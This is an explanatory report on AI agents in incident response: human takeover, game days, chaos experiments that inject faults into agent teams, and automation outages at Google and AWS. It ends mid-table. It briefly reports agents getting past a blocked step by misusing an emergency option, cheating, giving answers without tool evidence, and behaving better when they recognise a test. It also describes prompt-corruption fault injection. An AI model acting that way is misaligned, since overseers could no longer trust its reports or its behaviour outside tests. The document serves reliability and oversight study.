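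Even after a good handover, the person taking over may be unable to command. Mary's colleagues abroad took over from people who had worked at human speed and could explain what they had done by phone. A person who takes over from agents may face a record too long to read in time. If nine agents have each written 2,000 words, reading it all at 250 words a minute takes 72 minutes, longer than the total outage a 99.9 percent target allows in a month.

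The agents will also tend to escalate the incidents they couldn't solve, so the person gets the hardest ones. If agents normally run the service, that person may not have worked on it for months. Google warns that incident management skills fade quickly without constant use, and automation can weaken other skills too.

Maguire describes how NASA flight controllers who were not responsible for a problem could follow it as it developed by listening to mission control's voice channels. If they had to join in, they needed little briefing. A company could similarly alert a person when its agents declare an incident and let them follow a short live summary, long before the agents ask for help. Because these alerts will sometimes wake people, they make sense only for incidents that threaten a large part of the error budget or could have irreversible effects.

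When the agents ask for help, the commanding agent should follow Google's rule and stay in charge until the person explicitly accepts command. Until then, it should take only reversible actions that keep the service stable. The person also needs a way to stop every agent at once, like the emergency stop Google has built for its own agents.

Often the person doesn't need to take command. Someone who has just woken up may be unable to direct nine agents, but can still decide whether restoring the service quickly is worth losing an hour of customers' data. The agent can ask that one question, give the evidence for each option, and keep running the response. As in the fire service, the person would delegate the authority and keep the accountability, which is fair only if they had enough time and information to say no.

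## Game days and chaos engineering, for services and for agents

Engineers deliberately cause failures to test whether a company's plan for who takes command in an outage works. A game day is a planned exercise in which they break something large, or pretend to, and watch how the systems and the responders cope. In chaos engineering, they inject a small fault into a running system to test a prediction about what it will do.

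### From the announcement to the repeat test

Robbins's exercises at Amazon began with briefings for the whole company. Staff learned that something on the scale of a destroyed data center was coming, but not which data center or when. They usually had a few months to find single points of failure, parts whose loss would stop a service. Then, as Robbins tells it in the Communications of the ACM discussion, his team cut the power to a real facility without further notice and let everything fail naturally. For one exercise, he drew on his firefighting experience to script a fire minute by minute, and phoned the operations staff with updates while posing as a facilities worker. He wanted the drills to feel real partly to expose the private backup machines that some administrators kept for emergencies.

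According to *GameDay*, USENIX's report on one of his talks, he advised other companies to start with small failures that the team knows about in advance, and to turn off the thing everybody is afraid to turn off only once people trust the process.

Site reliability engineers at Google founded a similar program, Disaster Recovery Testing, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan's team announces the week or month of the exercise three to four months ahead. The exercise runs around the clock for 72 to 96 hours. Some engineers respond while others, the proctors, follow their conversations. Experts in "war rooms" step in if a test threatens real users. The biggest problems tend to surface on the first day. On the second day, teams run tests they wrote for their counterparts in other offices. Some tests remove people instead of machines, for example by making a whole team unreachable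 for 72 hours.

Google sends its engineers real alerts during the exercise and tries to mark them as tests, so that nobody puts a drill ahead of a genuine outage. In one exercise, the facility that the testers shut down turned out to house the paging system, and thousands of alerts piled up undelivered. When the testers restored the facility, all the alerts arrived at once, and the engineers couldn't tell which were real. Krishnan counts such a test as a success only if everything works when her team repeats it later. Google later repeated tests that had caused serious failures two or three years before, and the engineers resolved them easily.

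Disaster tests can reveal problems that a plan missed. *Weathering the Unexpected*, by Krishnan in Communications of the ACM, describes a test in which Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters and took down a data center in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some teams moved their services onto their own workstations, but this failed because the testers also disconnected headquarters, which they treated as part of the disaster area. The outage had also broken the login systems, so most teams couldn't log in to those workstations. Offices elsewhere had to take over the on-call work, but the outage had affected the system needed to redirect alerts to them. The approval-tracking software moved to another site successfully, but no one there could approve anything because everyone with that authority was at headquarters.

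The communications plan also worked poorly. In the first exercise, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it and tried to join, but the line could hold only 40.

Such exercises occupy hundreds of engineers for days, and Google's have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Every test therefore needs a technical review and a plan for reversing it. A team that knows its service won't survive a test can exempt it, but the exemption counts as a failure. Afterwards the organizers spend a couple of weeks sorting about a thousand issues. Krishnan says they can close 80 to 85 percent of them with little effort of their own, but she doesn't say how many outages this has prevented.

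Krishnan found that the best predictor of whether a department would cooperate was how it had handled earlier outages. Departments with a history of "hunts for the guilty" were more reluctant, understandably, since a drill is likely to produce new mistakes that people could be blamed for. The people who vouched for an agent might be reluctant for the same reason, even though the agent itself won't be.

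### What a drill leaves out

Allspaw, who ran game days at Etsy, questions how well they train people. In *Training Organizational Resilience in Escalating Situations* (Kitchen Soap), he writes that the exercises companies describe in public mostly test infrastructure and applications, under controlled conditions and with a narrow range of failures. These exercises build confidence but don't put responders under the mental load of a real surprise, when nobody knows what is wrong or whether two symptoms are connected.

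Allspaw passes on advice from safety researchers for designing harder drills. The problem should be one that people can't solve within their usual roles. Organizers can make it look familiar at first, with strong clues, and then have it depart subtly from the familiar pattern to see whether the team clings to its first diagnosis. Or they can flood the team with new warnings to see whether it changes its diagnosis with each one. Allspaw would like to think that such a drill is possible, though he suspects that nothing teaches as well as a real outage.

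Both traps would suit agents too. An agent doesn't panic, but it can settle on a fix too soon, as Wu found with Claude.

### A chaos experiment, step by step

Netflix's best-known contribution is Chaos Monkey, which the company described publicly in 2012. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains that the program shuts down servers at random to make sure that the system can replace them automatically. Engineers know that any server may be shut down on an ordinary weekday, so they have to design for it.

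Besides losing servers, a system can fail because its services handle errors badly. Netflix consists of hundreds of small services that call one another, and many have fallbacks, such as showing popular films when personal recommendations are unavailable. Fallbacks seldom run, so their faults go unnoticed. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that traced 92 percent of catastrophic system failures to incorrect error handling. It also describes how a fallback can make a failure worse. In its example, an overloaded service C returns errors to service B, whose own fallback is broken. Because B is failing, service A falls back to calling C directly, which adds to C's overload.

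Netflix built a platform to test fallbacks on live traffic. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain it with the bookmarks service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching:

1. The engineers define normal behavior, mainly as the number of videos that users successfully start each second.
2. They predict that this number will hold up if the bookmarks service fails. Viewers would lose their place but could still watch.
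3. The platform picks 1 percent of users at random for the experiment and another 1 percent as a control group. It sends each group to its own small copy of the servers that call the bookmarks service, two servers each where the full service has 180.
4. For the experimental group only, every call to the bookmarks service returns an error.
5. The platform compares video starts, errors and server health between the groups.
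6. If the experimental group suffers too much, the platform stops the experiment early. It counts video starts every second for this purpose, because Netflix's main monitoring data is typically five minutes old.

Both groups use small, newly started sets of servers at the same time of day, so a difference between them probably comes from the fault.

The small groups also limit the blast radius, meaning how much of the system one failure can damage. If the prediction is wrong and the 1 percent of users in the experimental group can't watch anything for 30 minutes, the loss equals 0.3 minutes of total outage, assuming steady traffic. That is about 7 percent of the monthly error budget of a 99.99 percent service, which allows 4.3 minutes. An automatic stop after one minute would reduce this to about 0.2 percent. Netflix also runs experiments only on weekdays from nine to five, when engineers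 are at work, and allows all of them together to affect at most 5 percent of the traffic in any region.

At first, engineers had to set up their own experiments, and only a few teams did so regularly. The platform's developers then wrote software called Monocle that maps what each service depends on and generates the experiments itself. It ranks dependencies by multiplying four numbers:

criticality = type of dependency × share of requests that use it × (1 + retries) × links to other dependencies

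Monocle converts the type and the share into scores. A fallback wrapper scores 100, for example, and a plain network call scores 1. Monocle then multiplies the result by a weight for the kind of fault and by +1 if the experiment is safe or −1 if it is unsafe. It runs only experiments with a positive score. A failure experiment is unsafe when there is no fallback, so Monocle flags the missing fallback instead of causing an outage.

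The experiments exposed several badly set timeouts and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, a 900-millisecond delay left so many requests waiting that the software had no capacity for new ones. The remedy was a shorter timeout. Gathering all the settings on one screen exposed other inconsistent timeouts without an experiment.

Basiri and colleagues don't report how many outages their experiments prevented, but they acknowledge the experiments' limits. One service passed a test in which calls to it returned errors, but the platform couldn't imitate a later incident in which all the service's servers disappeared from the company's internal directory. A fault that affects one rare brand of television hardly changes the total number of video starts, so the experiments can miss it. Whenever an automated experiment reported a weakness,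 someone had to spend a long time checking that it was real.

### Where to inject a fault into a team of agents

Researchers often break a service to see whether an agent can repair it. Testing the agents' own reliability requires breaking something that they depend on:

| Fault | How to inject it | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | Return an error, a delayed answer or none | Retry a few times, then report the failure |
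| Stale or incomplete data | Alter the tool's answer but keep its format valid | Notice the gap and check another source |
| Misleading context | Add a contradiction or a false claim to the instructions | Ask, or verify before acting |
| Faulty teammate | Rewrite one agent's messages or job description | Catch the error before passing it on |
| Missing supervisor | Stop the coordinating agent partway through | Pass command to another agent, or halt safely |

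*MA-Mesh* (2026) adapts Chaos Monkey by interrupting agents mid-task. It also corrupts their prompts and messages, and one test combines all of these faults. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends injecting faults where one agent delegates to another, because an error "gains authority each time an agent relays it".

Agents handle obvious faults much better than quiet ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent setups on twelve types of fault, with ten runs of each. On average, the agents handled 92 percent of the faults in which a tool malfunctioned, but only about 48 percent of those in which it returned bad data. *agentchaos sdk* (2026), a software package for such tests, similarly reports that cut-off and empty replies from a model do more damage than dramatic faults because they spread silently. They are also hard to trace, and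 diagnosis succeeded for only 4.3 percent of the cut-off replies.

Chaos Monkey alone would therefore be a poor test for agents, since it imitates a failure that announces itself.

### What counts as normal when answers vary

Netflix can compare two groups of users by counting video starts. Two healthy runs of an agent may use different tools in a different order and word their reports differently, so a difference between runs doesn't always mean something went wrong. Engineers can check the final state instead. In *ReliabilityBench*, a flight-booking run succeeds if the database shows a confirmed reservation for the right passenger, whatever steps the agent took.

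One successful run proves little, so normal behavior has to be a rate, and the experiment needs enough runs to show a change in it. If the success rate is p₁ without the fault and p₂ with it, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent takes about 200 runs in each group, and a fall from 90 to 85 percent takes nearly 700. Netflix gets such numbers from live traffic in moments. An operator of agents may have to pay for every run.

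For *ReliabilityBench*, Aayush Gupta wrote only 20 tasks, in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and ran each twice per setting. The light, medium and heavy fault profiles make about 7.5, 17.5 and 27.5 percent of tool calls fail. The experiments used the medium profile, in which timeouts and rate limits each make up a quarter of the faults and the rest are incomplete answers, changed data formats and stale data. Gupta compared ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures. The medium profile lowered ReAct's reliability by 7.5 percent and Reflexion's by 10 percent. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

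Gupta also injected some faults separately and concluded that rate limits, where a tool refuses further requests for a while, do the most harm. His percentages convert into these counts:

| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 |
| Incomplete answers only | 78 |
| Mixture | 77 |
| Rate limits only | 75 |

The results for the worst fault and the mixture differ by two runs, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. The benchmark is most useful as a design for larger experiments.

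In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran a chaos experiment on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions among developers of such tools. For comparison, they also did runs with the same software between the agent and its tools, but without it changing anything. The average score for completing the task was 8.08 out of 10 in those runs and 3.23 across the 450 runs with faults. The larger of the two models had about six times as many parameters as the smaller one, but kept no greater share of its score.

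That fall probably overstates how fragile the agents were. About 91 percent of the injected faults were permanent, and an agent whose only tool is permanently broken can't finish the job, however sensibly it acts. An agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools in 27 runs with faults and in 21 control runs without them, so broken tools can't be the only cause of such answers.

When a fault is permanent, experimenters should predict that the agent will report the problem and do no harm. Some of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested got past a blocked step by misusing an emergency option, and a resilience test that scored only completed tasks would have counted this as a success. A chaos experiment on agents should therefore count forbidden actions as well as successes. It should usually run in a copy of the system, or with the agents unable to change anything, because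 an agent that believes false data can do damage that an automatic stop won't reverse.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises companies to inject faults into their agents at least monthly. For each fault, they should write down beforehand which fallback ought to start, how much worse the service may get and how quickly it should recover.

### One bad teammate, in different organizations

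Two studies that put faults into differently organized teams seem to contradict each other:

| Organization | Fall in performance with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite a faulty message (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| In a line | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, sabotaged one agent in each of six teams, either by rewriting its job description so that it would make subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Hierarchies held up best. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, and found that a hierarchy did as badly as a line of agents.

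The two studies used different kinds of hierarchy. Huang and colleagues attribute their result to a senior agent that saw several agents' answers to the same problem and could reject the bad one. Zhou and colleagues gave their supervisor only one worker, so it had nothing to compare that worker's message with. Their flat team did better because the worker sent its evidence to the deciding agent both directly and through a checker, and the injected fault affected only the route through the checker.

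In both studies, the more resilient teams had a second source of information. On one set of administrative tasks, when the message carrying the evidence disappeared, the flat team succeeded in at least 94 percent of runs, while the other teams always failed. A second route for the evidence barely helped when the original request was lost, because the worker then never produced any evidence. Zhou and colleagues also found that recovery fails if the same fault reaches every route, as it might if all the agents read one corrupted document.

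Changing the organization to the flat team recovered 19 to 27 percent of the failed runs, while changing the model recovered between 0.2 and 4.5 percent. When part of a message went missing but the rest still looked valid, 76 percent of the resulting failures produced no immediate sign of trouble. The scoring was strict, though, and a run with the right answer could still fail for lack of evidence.

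A reviewer can supply the second look, provided it is free to disagree. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that three teams of agents could normally complete, injected 15 types of fault, and counted how many tasks each team still completed. One fault was an instruction to an agent to accept everything from a teammate as the absolute truth. Under this fault, a team that wrote software in a fixed sequence completed none of its tasks. A team with a built-in critic still completed 71 percent when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, but only 6 percent on GPT-5, normally the stronger model. Jia and colleagues think GPT-5 followed the bad instruction too faithfully. The comparison between teams is rough because they did different kinds of work, but the comparison between models used the same team.

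Huang and colleagues tried adding an agent that inspects messages and telling every agent to challenge what it receives. Together these recovered up to 96.4 percent of the lost performance. Their teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Srinivasan and colleagues later found that mutual review didn't reliably make teams of newer models safer. Catching a planted error in a message may be easier than noticing a problem that no agent is responsible for.

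These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the coordinator is missing. An operator could predict either that another agent will take over the right to make changes or that all changes will stop, then test the prediction by stopping the coordinator at random moments in a copy of the system. The worst outcome would be two agents that each act as coordinator.

### When the agent knows it is a drill

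Google can tell its engineers that an alert is part of an exercise and still learn most of what it wants to know, because knowing the emergency is fake doesn't help a tired engineer find a missing document. This is largely true of drills that test an agent's skill, but not of drills that test whether it follows the rules, because an agent that recognizes a test could behave well only until the test ends.

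Models are fairly good at recognizing tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means roughly that, given one test and one real case, it would rate the test as the likelier test 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for anyone who designs drills for agents.

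Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were being tested. Ozer and Nti's experiments (2026) provide less direct evidence. Some of their agents cheated even after considering whether anyone would notice, so awareness of an observer doesn't always produce good behavior.

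Operators can make drills harder to recognize by replaying real incidents instead of inventing tidy ones, and by putting the label that marks an alert as a test where only people can read it. They can also search the agents' reasoning for remarks about being tested, though finding none doesn't prove that the agents believed the drill was real. Above all, they can compare how often agents break rules in drills and in ordinary work. If agents break rules much less often in drills, the drills don't show how they ordinarily behave.

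Netflix's method of injecting faults into live traffic would disguise a test most convincingly, because everything except the fault is real. It is also the most dangerous method. It is suitable for delaying a response from a tool that only reads data, but not for sending a false report that a customer wants an account deleted.

### What an agent keeps from a drill

Robbins learned from the fire service that one exercise is never enough, because people build skill through repetition. Repetition alone doesn't improve an agent that starts each session afresh, so someone has to store the lesson outside the session, as they would after a real incident, and then run the drill again to see whether the change helped.

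*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a system that automatically records how an agent responds to faults. It injects a fault into a cluster of servers, lets the agent respond, labels and stores the outcome, and retrieves that record when the next incident occurs. The paper presents its case study as falsifying the idea that the benefits of such retrieval compound, so operators shouldn't assume that an agent will keep improving as its archive grows. They can test their own archive by running the same faults with and without it.

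A new model should repeat the old drills before it takes over. The alarms need testing too, as Wu learned when he broke something on purpose and no alarm went off.

### Switching the agents off

Google's exercises exclude key staff, experts and leaders to find out whether everyone else can manage without them. In an agent organization, the experts may be agents, so the equivalent exercise is to switch them off and see whether people can still run the service. People might have to do this without warning if the model's supplier had an outage, the developer withdrew the model, or the operators stopped trusting it.

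Such a drill could follow the pattern of a chaos experiment. The operators choose one service and a weekday morning, and predict that people will keep the service within its objective. They withdraw the agents' credentials instead of asking them to stop, and check that no other program restores the credentials, because a similar mishap took down Reddit in 2016. They then inject a modest fault, because if nothing breaks, the drill shows only that the service can run unattended. They record how long people take to notice the fault and to end the harm to users, and bring the agents back if the drill uses more than an agreed share of the error budget.

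People may well find that they lack a permission only agents have used for months, or that the only instructions are notes written for a model. Google's staff had a similar problem when they had to buy diesel for a data center's generators without the usual approvers. There was a documented emergency procedure, but nobody there knew where to find it, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

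There may also be too few people to take over the agents' work. If agents handle 200 tasks a day and a person needs 15 minutes for each, the work takes 50 hours a day, or more than six full shifts. A company that employs two people has to decide beforehand which tasks can wait. Following Google's rule about exemptions, the operators can exempt a service from the exercise if they know people can't run it, but they should record it as a failure and decide whether they can accept depending on agents for it.

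Everyone who might have to take over when automation fails should practice doing so in more than one game day. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to handle its failures. An annual drill may show that people have lost skills but do little to restore them.

The exercise includes turning the agents back on. By then people have changed settings, postponed jobs and perhaps left a repair half done, and an agent that resumes from its old notes could undo their work within seconds. The agents should start with read-only access and regain write access only after a person has checked the agents' description of the system's current state.

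## What automation did to reliability before AI agents

Long before AI agents, software companies automated much of their operations work with programs that follow rules engineers wrote in advance. These programs repair common faults faster than people can. They have also caused some very large outages, which engineers sometimes had to end without a procedure to follow.

### From a script to a self-repairing database

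In its 2016 book, Google sorts automation into five stages. Its example is a database with a master copy and several replicas. If the master fails, another copy has to take over, a step called failover:

1. An engineer carries out the failover by hand.
2. An engineer writes a script for it and keeps the script in a personal folder.
3. The engineer adds the database to a general failover script that everyone uses.
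4. The database comes with its own failover script.
5. The database detects the problem and fails over without anyone's help.

The stages differ in who maintains the code and who starts it. A script kept separately from the database stops working when the database changes and nobody updates the script. Failover scripts are especially prone to this because months can pass between runs.

Google's advertising database shows why a team might need the later stages. In 2008 Google's engineers began moving the database to Borg, a system that assigns programs to machines and may move each program once or twice a week. Every time a database master moved, people needed 30 to 90 minutes to complete the failover. One 90-minute failover a week would make the database unavailable 0.9 percent of the time, and Google estimated that it could achieve at most 99 percent availability by hand. To meet the error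 budget, each failover had to take less than 30 seconds, which was impossible with any manual procedure.

In 2009 the team finished Decider, a program that completed failovers within 30 seconds 95 percent of the time. Two 30-second failovers a week add up to about 0.01 percent downtime. The team's routine work fell by 95 percent, but developers had to add code to every application to handle the interruptions.

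Automation can also get worse with age. Google's service teams once wrote the code that set up their services in each new data center cluster, then let a separate team run it to save time. Setup was faster at first. But the systems changed more than a thousand times a day, and the separate team didn't know the services well enough to keep the code up to date. The service teams had little reason to make their services easy to set up. The process became slow and inaccurate again, and Google recovered by making each service team responsible for its own setup code.

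### When an empty list meant every machine

Google's *Emergency Response* describes an accident with a program that retired old servers. During a routine test, engineers submitted two requests in a row to retire the same small installation. On the second request, the program looked up the machines in the rack, got an empty result, and passed it to the machine database as a filter. The database treated the empty filter as no restriction, so the program began erasing the disks of every installation of that type in the world.

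The first alert looked like a local problem, so the engineers on call followed normal procedure and moved traffic away from that location. Then alerts arrived from everywhere, and the engineers switched off all the team's automation. Within an hour they had sent all the traffic to larger installations, which Google managed differently and had built to carry the full load. Users may have noticed slower responses.

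Erasing the machines took less than an hour, but rebuilding most of them took three days. The reinstallation system could not handle thousands of machines at once, and the engineers split into three groups that each did one step of the work by hand. The last machines took another month or two. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018), a talk by two Google engineers, gives a slightly different account, in which an engineer was trying to retire one rack manually and the cleanup took two days. In both versions, the cause was a query that matched far too many machines.

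Google has had similar accidents. One team left the first disk of each storage machine unused to make the machines respond faster. A year later, a program that treated machines with an unused first disk as empty wiped several petabytes of data, though Google had other copies. Perot and Schulman describe another case, in which a script for retiring old network switches began selecting every load balancer of a certain type because the underlying data had changed. Traffic kept flowing only because the load balancers had received no command to stop.

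In each case, the program applied its rule to data that didn't mean what the programmer had assumed. A person who asked for a list of machines and got an empty one would probably have stopped to find out why.

Google's remedy was to put a separate safety service between such programs and the machines. A program submits the machine and the action it wants to take, and the service approves or refuses and gives a reason. Perot and Schulman give examples of its rules:

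- Retire at most 1 percent of a data center's load balancers per hour.
- Restart a machine only if no customer's virtual machine is running on it.
- Refuse work that could affect web search if its on-call engineer has recently received an alert.
- Stop approving an action if recent actions of the same kind caused damage.

A faulty script retiring 1 percent of a data center's load balancers an hour would need about four days to retire them all, and somebody should notice before then. Perot and Schulman say that the service, which has run since 2009, has prevented many outages, but they don't say how many. The service's own settings can also be wrong, so Google tests them, introduces changes slowly and keeps an emergency stop.

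### Bainbridge's ironies

Google's engineers had to rebuild the machines by hand, and there were too many for the tools to handle. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation tends to leave people with this kind of work and makes them worse at it. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators also have to do two new jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

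Operators need practice to take over from automation, and the automation has removed that practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency leaves no time for that. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over when something has already gone wrong.

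Monitoring the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

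Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or training them on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need operators to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

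Bainbridge supported the steps of this argument with research on skill and attention, but she did not measure how often automated plants had accidents because operators were out of practice. Part of her argument also applies less to software, since engineers don't control a database by touch. A blog commentary, *Ironies of automation* (2020), points out that she assumed people had once done each automated task themselves, whereas many of today's systems were automated from the start. This seems to make her problem worse, because the supervisors in her plants could at least draw on their years as manual operators, and she already doubted that the next generation would have those skills.

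Google accepts Bainbridge's argument and adds that the manual controls may no longer exist by the time people need them. It prefers systems that repair themselves and whose inner workings are visible to engineers. Such systems should need human intervention less often, which, by Bainbridge's reasoning, will make each intervention harder.

### Fourteen hours in Virginia

On the night of October 19, 2025, a large part of Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, failed in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the programs that maintain the network address of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Other computers look up this address in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses.

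A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in different groups of data centers, so that the failure of one doesn't stop the updates. Each copy picks up the latest plan and applies it to a series of DNS records. The outage began when two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

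1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it. It met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every record.
4. The second Enactor then began its cleanup, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
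5. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its only check was by now long out of date.
6. The cleanup deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The main record was left without any addresses.
7. With the active plan gone, none of the Enactors could apply another one.

Each Enactor did what its programmers intended. Running several protected AWS against the loss of one but also made the race condition possible. This failure is close to Sagan's argument that redundancy can do more harm than good, and it is a clear case of Perrow's unforeseen interaction between parts.

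New connections to DynamoDB started failing at 11:48 p.m. Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m. DynamoDB was working normally by 2:40, but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about 80 percent of its 14.5 hours came after the original fault was fixed.

The delay came from other automated systems. One of them manages the physical machines on which AWS starts customers' virtual servers. It holds a lease on each machine and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage these leases expired, and AWS couldn't start new virtual servers on a machine without one. Once DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew all the expired leases, but there were so many that the renewals timed out before they finished. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the system was fully occupied but made no progress.

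| What failed | Why | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address | The record was empty and no Enactor could replace it | Restored it by hand |
| Starting new virtual servers | Lease renewals overloaded the manager | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines |
| Network settings for new servers | A backlog had built up while the leases were missing | Reduced the load until the backlog cleared |
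| Load balancers | Health checks failed on servers still waiting for network settings | Turned off automatic failover for about four and a half hours |

The load balancers show how automation can spread a failure. Their health checks removed servers that seemed broken, then restored them when the next check succeeded. Removing and restoring servers slowed the checks, which caused the automation to take whole groups of data centers out of service, though much of the equipment it removed was healthy.

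The AWS support center had a similar failure. It moved to another region as planned, and its designers had prepared for the account system not to respond. Instead, the account system returned invalid responses, and the support center locked out legitimate customers.

The lease problem fits Bainbridge's argument well. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for it, so the engineers carefully tried several remedies for almost two hours before one worked. But AWS doesn't say whether they were slow because they lacked practice or because the problem was new to everyone. Its report also can't show how many failures the same programs had prevented. Those programs maintained hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which people could hardly have kept up to date by hand.

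AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, much like Google's 1 percent rule, and to add tests of the lease system's recovery.

### Thirty minutes, or three people on a valve

In some industries, faulty automation can do serious damage before an engineer can stop it. According to Google, a software fault in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in a few hours. A former trading engineer told Google that the trading industry has since become more cautious about automation.

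Two other former insiders described opposite rules in the nuclear field. One had served on a submarine in the US nuclear Navy, which avoided automation at the time. Operating a valve took an operator, a supervisor and a third person on the phone to the officer in charge of engineering. The Navy thought a machine might miss a problem that a person would spot, and could make a large, irreparable mistake very quickly. The other insider said the rule of thumb in Britain's civil nuclear industry was to automate any response a plant had to make in less than 30 minutes.

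Each account is one person's recollection, but the rules conflict less than they seem to. Opening a valve during ordinary operation can usually wait a minute, so requiring three people does little harm and may prevent an irreversible mistake. The British rule covers emergencies in which people would act too late. Bainbridge went further for failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that engineers should build a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that they shouldn't build the plant if they can't do so and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

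Software companies could use both rules. A service with a 99.99 percent availability target may be down for only 4.3 minutes a month. An engineer who has to wake up and read an alert will usually be too late, so at least the first response has to be automatic. Google sees no sense in making someone press a button just to keep a system running. But retiring old servers is never urgent, and nobody can restore an erased disk. Under the Navy's rule, a second person would have looked at the list before any disks were erased.

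Deciding whether automation should remove unhealthy servers from a load balancer without a person's approval is harder, because the removal is urgent but can do widespread harm. Automation can remove a small share of the servers immediately and leave larger removals to a person, roughly as AWS's planned limit would do.

### Seventy-five percent of what?

The accidents described so far are famous ones, which are weak evidence of how automation usually performs. Nash (2024) tried to study this more systematically in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*. Nash runs the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 reports in which companies describe their own software incidents. Nash searched it for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm", found 459 reports, and kept 189 after closer reading. Nash then coded what automation had done in each incident,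 such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it.

People had to intervene to resolve 75 percent of the incidents. Nash also found that automation often played several roles in an incident and could unexpectedly make it worse. The AWS outage, which came a year later, had all of these features.

The 75 percent covers only published incidents, and companies seldom publish a report when automation repairs a fault before anyone notices. Suppose automation fixes 9,900 of 10,000 faults, and the other 100 become public incidents. If people have to intervene in 75 of those, they intervene in 75 percent of the reported incidents but only 0.75 percent of the faults. The study shows that incidents serious enough to publish still mostly need people, as Bainbridge would predict. It can't show that automation usually fails, or that companies would do better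 with less of it. The keyword search also can't show how often automation contributes to incidents in general.

DORA, a research program now run by Google, surveys technology workers about their teams' practices and results, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In its 2022 survey, the relationship between adopting site reliability engineering practices and reliability was J-shaped. Teams that had adopted only a few of the practices reported no gain in reliability, or even a loss, while those that had adopted many reported clear improvements.

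This could mean that the practices take time to work, or that teams that got nothing from them gave up, leaving mostly successful teams among the heavy users. A survey at one point in time can't show which explanation is right. Respondents also rate both their practices and their results, so a team that is proud of its work may score itself highly on both. And a team that has just installed good monitoring will learn of failures it used to miss, so it may report more of them, much as Edmondson's better-led hospital units reported more drug errors. Such surveys can still show which practices and results tend to occur together across many companies, which no single outage report can do.

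### Why the average repair time misleads

Companies often judge a new tool by mean time to repair, the average length of their outages. Most outages are short and a few are very long, so the few long ones largely determine the average. Here is an invented team's record for one quarter, followed by three possible next quarters:

| Quarter | Outages | Total downtime | Mean time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
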